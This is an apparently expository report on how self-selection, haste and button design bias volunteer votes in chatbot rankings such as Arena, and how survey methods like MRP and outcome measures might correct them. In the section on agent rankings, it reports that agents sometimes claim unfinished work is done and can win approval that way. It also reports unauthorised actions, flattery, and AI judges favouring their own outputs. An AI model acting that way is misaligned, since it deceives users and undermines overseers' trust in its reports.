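| Planted votes | Who answers and how | Logins, vote limits | Mostly simulations | Fewer honest voters |
| Models tuned to voters | Outside the survey | Measuring outcomes | Fact checks rank models differently from votes | New targets to tune for |

Correcting only one bias can increase the total error. Suppose self-selection adds two percentage points to a model's win rate, and voters' preference for long answers subtracts two. The errors cancel, so the published figure is correct by chance. An operator who corrects only for self-selection will make it two points too low.

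### Random panels and quotas

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should borrow survey methods because labelling data resembles answering a survey, especially when people say which response they prefer. They illustrate self-selection with a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely both to volunteer to label photographs of parking violations and to see a violation where others don't.

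One remedy is to train evaluators until they all judge alike. This works better for identifying parking violations than for comparing chatbots, because it would remove the differences in taste that a ranking ought to reflect. The alternatives are to recruit a better mix of evaluators or to adjust the results afterwards.

A probability panel invites people chosen at random, for example from a list of addresses, so nobody is invited because they volunteered. But people can still refuse. The response rate for random telephone polls in the United States fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. Eckman and colleagues also note that many people have no interest in labelling data for AI.

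The cost depends on how many models the panel ranks. With ten closely matched models, the panel needs about 10,400 decisive votes to estimate the gap between any two of them to within 20 rating points. If a tenth of comparisons end in a tie, as on HUMAINE, it needs about 11,600 comparisons. At ten minutes each and HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour, participants' pay would come to about £17,400. Ranking all 427 models in Arena's November 2026 text ranking to the same precision would cost about £820,000, and new models would soon make the results out of date.

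A panel would be more affordable as a check on the volunteers. Its verdicts on a few pairs of models could serve as a benchmark, as election results do for pollsters. About 1,540 decisive votes on a pair would measure the panel's preference to within 2.5 percentage points. If the volunteers' preference differed by more than that, the operator would have direct evidence of bias.

Quotas are a cheaper remedy. A researcher accepts volunteers until each group reaches its target size, which guarantees enough older people without giving each of them a large weight. However, the older people who fill the quota still chose to volunteer. An open arena could apply quotas only by turning visitors away or ignoring some of their votes.

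### How the Xbox polls corrected a volunteer sample

The best case for correcting a large volunteer sample comes from a poll that asked Xbox players how they would vote in the 2012 American presidential election (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015, *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*). Over 45 days, 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. The sample was 93% male and 65% aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. The raw answers wrongly pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

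The magazine *Literary Digest* made a similar mistake in 1936. It received more than two million replies to a postal survey and predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won all but two states. Its respondents were mostly its own subscribers and people who owned cars or telephones.

Wang and colleagues corrected their sample with multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP. Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Each combination of answers defined a cell, such as white male Democrats aged 18 to 29 in Ohio with a given education, ideology and past vote. The 176,256 cells held fewer than two respondents each on average, so averaging the answers within each cell would have been useless.

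They therefore used regression to estimate opinion in each cell. One regression predicted whether a person supported either main candidate. Another predicted whether those who did supported Barack Obama:

P(Obama) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × state's last result + b_state + b_sex + b_race + b_age + b_education + b_party + b_ideology + b_2008 vote))

Each b is an adjustment for one characteristic. As in HUMAINE's hierarchical model, the adjustment for a small group stays close to the average unless the group's data clearly differ from it. The model estimates separate adjustments for older people, women and Ohio, so it can produce a sensible estimate for older women in Ohio even if none of them answered.

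The post-stratification step combined the cells:

estimate = sum of (N_j × ŷ_j) / sum of N_j

Here ŷ_j is the estimated support in cell j, and N_j is the number of voters in that cell. Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so they could have made the calculation before the 2012 election.

On the day before the election, the corrected national figure was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The average error across the states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points. Women aged 65 and over were rare on Xbox, but their estimated support for Obama was 49.5%, close to the 48.5% in the exit poll. The estimates for some larger groups were less accurate. The one for white moderates was seven points too high, so the national figure was accurate partly because errors offset one another.

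This was one election, and the researchers published their method after the result was known. They also had unusually good information, because a person's party and last vote strongly predict their next vote. Age and sex may only weakly predict which chatbot someone prefers. The closest equivalent to party and past vote in an arena might be the assistant a person normally uses. The operator could ask visitors which one they use before their first battle and compare the answers with a representative survey of chatbot users.

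Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the same Xbox poll data for party affiliation and found that few of the apparent swings were real changes of opinion. Most came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. Gelman, one of the researchers, explains that supporters of a candidate who is doing well are more likely to answer polls. A successful launch could draw a company's admirers to an arena in the same way. They wouldn't know which answer came from the company's model, but they might still prefer its familiar style.

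### When the motive is missing from the weights

Like weighting by age, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) assumes that the people who take part from each cell think like those who don't. This assumption fails if a motive affects both whether people vote and which answers they prefer, and the cells don't record that motive.

Suppose a fifth of the people in one cell enjoy testing chatbots and the rest only want help with their work. The testers prefer model A to model B 65% of the time and the others prefer it 45% of the time, so A's true share in the cell is 49%. If testers are ten times as likely to vote in an arena, they make up 71% of the voters from that cell, and A gets 59% of the votes. Dividing the cell by education wouldn't help unless education separated the testers from the others.

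The operator could ask visitors about their motive and add it to the cells, but would also need to know how common that motive is in the population. Wang and colleagues could get the number of Republicans from an exit poll, but no census counts people who test chatbots for fun. A random survey could estimate that number. It should probably ask how many different chatbots people tried last month instead of asking about motives, because stated motives may be unreliable. LabintheWild volunteers rated helping science highly but seldom chose slogans about it.

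The same problem affects training data. Eckman (2025) presented Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), a correction that repeats the labels of under-represented groups until the mix matches the population. The researchers simulated two types of labeller with different habits and varied their shares. Models trained on an unbalanced mix gave less accurate probabilities, and PAIR reduced the error. In a simulation, though, the researchers know each labeller's type and the correct mix. Eckman lists as open questions which population to match and how to use weights in training.

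### Checking whether voters read the answers

Timing data are the easiest remedy to start with because they require nothing extra from voters. Survey researchers record how long people spend on each screen, what device they use and sometimes how they move the mouse. Someone who votes five seconds after two long answers appear probably hasn't read both.

A fast vote isn't always careless. Chatbots display their answers gradually, so people can start reading before an answer is complete, and a programmer may spot a fatal mistake in the first line. Deleting fast votes would also disproportionately remove battles with short answers, which would change the mix of questions. It is safer to calculate the ranking with and without the fastest votes. If the order stays the same, haste probably isn't responsible for it. Eckman and colleagues warn that such tracking raises privacy concerns.

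The site could also ask hasty voters to slow down. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frederick Conrad and colleagues in which immediate feedback slowed people who were rushing through web surveys and didn't make them quit early. This is the most encouraging result on participation, but an arena visitor who already has a useful answer has less reason to stay than a survey respondent who has agreed to complete a questionnaire.

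Attention checks, such as the instruction "Choose yellow below", test more directly whether survey respondents are reading. Eckman and colleagues hadn't seen such checks in labelling work, although some projects mix in examples with known answers. An arena could occasionally show a battle in which one answer is obviously broken, for example because it responds to a different question.

A single attention check is weak evidence about any one voter. If careful readers pass 95% of the time and random clickers pass 50% of the time, half the clickers will pass. Several checks would catch more of them, but most people don't vote often enough to be given several.

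The checks would work better for estimating the share of voters across the whole site who click at random, which wouldn't require the operator to exclude anyone. If 86% of voters passed, about 20% must have been clicking at random, and 2,000 checks would be enough to estimate that share to within three or four percentage points. Zhao and colleagues lacked this number when they simulated apathetic voters.

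Excluding people who fail attention checks could bias the sample, since bored volunteers on LabintheWild were more likely to fail them. In an arena, using a deliberately broken answer as a check would also annoy visitors who needed help with a real question.

A more demanding remedy is to ask voters for written reasons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that having to explain a vote may make apathetic people think harder or abstain, and that the explanations could help operators filter out bad votes. They cite a 2016 study by Tyler McDonnell and colleagues, in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who also had to copy out the passage they based each decision on judged more reliably, and experienced workers took hardly any longer.

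Those workers had to comply to get paid, but volunteers who dislike writing can stop voting. If they do, the remaining votes may be more careful but come from a narrower group. Explaining a preference can also change it. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analysed why they liked different jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. Voters can also now have a chatbot write a plausible reason for them.

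An arena could ask voters for their reasons in a random 5% of battles and compare those battles with the rest. This would show how many people the request drives away and whether those who stay choose different winners. The request should follow every type of vote. Survey respondents sometimes learn to answer "no" when "yes" leads to more questions, so an arena that asked for reasons only after decisive votes might teach people to click "tie".

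### Redesigning the buttons

Arena's four buttons don't let voters say that they can't judge. Someone who asks about a drug interaction may find two contradictory answers equally convincing. If they click "tie", their uncertainty counts as evidence that the models are equally good.

Some survey researchers worry that a "don't know" option gives people an easy way out, while others think forcing an opinion produces bad data. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, which Eckman and colleagues summarise, half the labellers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In another project that year, labellers marked text as uncertain more often in some genres, and the trained model performed worse on those genres.

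So the option may identify difficult cases without encouraging laziness, at least among labellers. In an arena, a "cannot judge" button that also revealed the models' names would satisfy curious visitors without adding a guess to the ranking. But people would probably use it most on hard questions, and leaving out those battles would give easy questions more influence. The operator would need to publish how often people clicked the button for each topic.

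When a voter chooses "Both are bad", the site doesn't learn which answer was better. It could instead ask which answer is better and then, separately, whether that answer is good enough. Rising standards would then affect only the second question, and the ranking would still use the first.

A labelling experiment supports asking questions separately. Kern and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned people to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language on either one screen or two. People who used two screens reported more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures, according to Eckman and colleagues. On a single screen, people may stop after finding the first label that seems to fit. Judging chatbots is a different task, but a voter who sees the option "both are bad" may likewise stop before deciding which is worse.

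Each added question also has a drawback, since people take more shortcuts as a survey gets longer. Asking two questions in every battle is probably reasonable, but ten would be too many for a visitor who came to write an email.

Rotating the order of the two answers can cancel out a preference for the one on the left, and it requires no extra effort from voters. But the order of battles can matter too. A terrible answer may make the next mediocre one look good, and tired voters may become careless. In a 2024 experiment, Beck and colleagues found that labellers were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later, though they couldn't determine why from the experiment's design.

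Random order doesn't remove such effects, but it spreads them evenly across the models. It conflicts with Arena's 2024 design, which chose each pair to provide as much information as possible. An operator could choose most battles this way, assign a small share completely at random, and then check whether the two sets give the same ranking.

Survey organisations also test their questions before using them. In cognitive interviews, they ask a few people to explain how they understand a question and how they reach an answer. Eckman's December 2025 guidance recommends testing both the instructions and the labelling page, and writing instructions at the reading level of an American 13- or 14-year-old. An arena could ask twenty people to talk aloud as they vote to find out whether they use "tie" to mean equally good, equally bad or "I gave up", though twenty would be too few to show how common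 each meaning is.

### Measuring outcomes instead of votes

Another approach relies less on people's stated preferences and more on what happens during a session. In June 2026 Arena introduced a ranking of agents, AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The site assigns each session to one randomly chosen model and analyses how the work goes. By August 13, the ranking covered 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions, according to Arena (2026).

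The score combines four signals, as Arena defined them in November.

| Signal | What Arena measures | Depends on the user's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user's last verdict on a task is approval or disapproval | Yes |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the next response after correcting the model | Yes |
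| Bash reliability | How few retries the model needs after its own mistake in a computer command | No |

For each signal, Arena estimates

effect of model m = average result with m − average result across all models, counted equally

The overall score is the average of the four effects. Because models are assigned at random, generous users and simple tasks should be spread evenly among them. This makes the comparison much fairer than one based on satisfaction scores from people who chose their own chatbot.

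Arena draws models at random, except that it may switch a session to another model if a response seems likely to fail. If the session still counts for the original model, an unreliable model could get credit for work that a better one finished.

Random assignment also can't make the users representative. In one week around the launch, writing and debugging code made up 26% of the 160,480 tasks. The ranking describes how well models serve people who choose Agent Mode, who may want different things than other workers do.

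Three of the four signals still depend on users' reactions, so an agent can earn approval despite mistakes that users miss. Suppose two agents each finish 80% of their tasks. One admits when it hasn't finished, and its users disapprove. The other always says it has finished, and half the users with unfinished tasks don't notice and approve. The honest agent gets 80% approval and the other gets 90%. Arena has found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. In October it launched an Alignment Index that tracks this, along with unauthorised actions and false claims about what the user said, using data from 90,000 sessions with 27 models.

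Flattery could also still affect the rankings. A pleasant agent may earn more praise for the same work, and a user may accept a confident correction without testing it. Users also judge each model on its own rather than against another, so approval can fall as their standards rise. Comparing models over the same weeks removes most of that drift, but a new model has been judged only by recent users, while an older model's score may still include approval from earlier, less demanding users. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which should reduce the difference.

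Curiosity matters less in Agent Mode, which doesn't reveal the model's name after feedback. But when a task is complete, the site asks users to give feedback or choose "keep working", and some may click whatever gets them to the next task. Users who don't click at all may also differ from those who do.

Users' decisions about an agent's work could provide better evidence than their clicks on a feedback button. Agent Mode can deliver code as a proposed change to a user's own project, which the user then accepts or rejects. People probably think harder about changing their own project than about rating an agent. They can still accept faulty code, so checking whether the code still works a month later would be a stronger measure.

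For factual questions, Arena can check the answer without relying on the user at all. In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact checks. AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each checkable claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties if they are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false. The software then looks for the ratings that minimise

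(1 − w) × mismatch with votes + w × mismatch with fact checks

where w is 25% by default. The checks covered about 130,000 text battles and found that 87% of claims were true. Answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false one.

Models' scores for factual accuracy were only weakly correlated with their scores from votes. As the weight given to factual accuracy increased, OpenAI and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Voters may miss many errors, or they may notice them but care more about other qualities. Either way, votes alone are a poor guide to which model is most accurate.

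The averages don't account for how serious an error is. An answer with nine trivial truths and one dangerous falsehood scores 90%, higher than an answer with two important truths and one harmless error. The 25% weight is also a choice, and a hospital might reasonably want a much higher one.

Replacing voters with AI judges would introduce new biases. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The fact-checking system should be less prone to this bias because it judges individual claims and because Arena adjusts the system's probabilities using previously verified claims.

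In November, Arena also tested AI agents that judge an app by using it, much as a customer would. Training a model on these judgements alone raised its score by 50 Arena points. Voters therefore liked the trained model's apps better, but it would take a separate test to find out whether those apps also had fewer faults.
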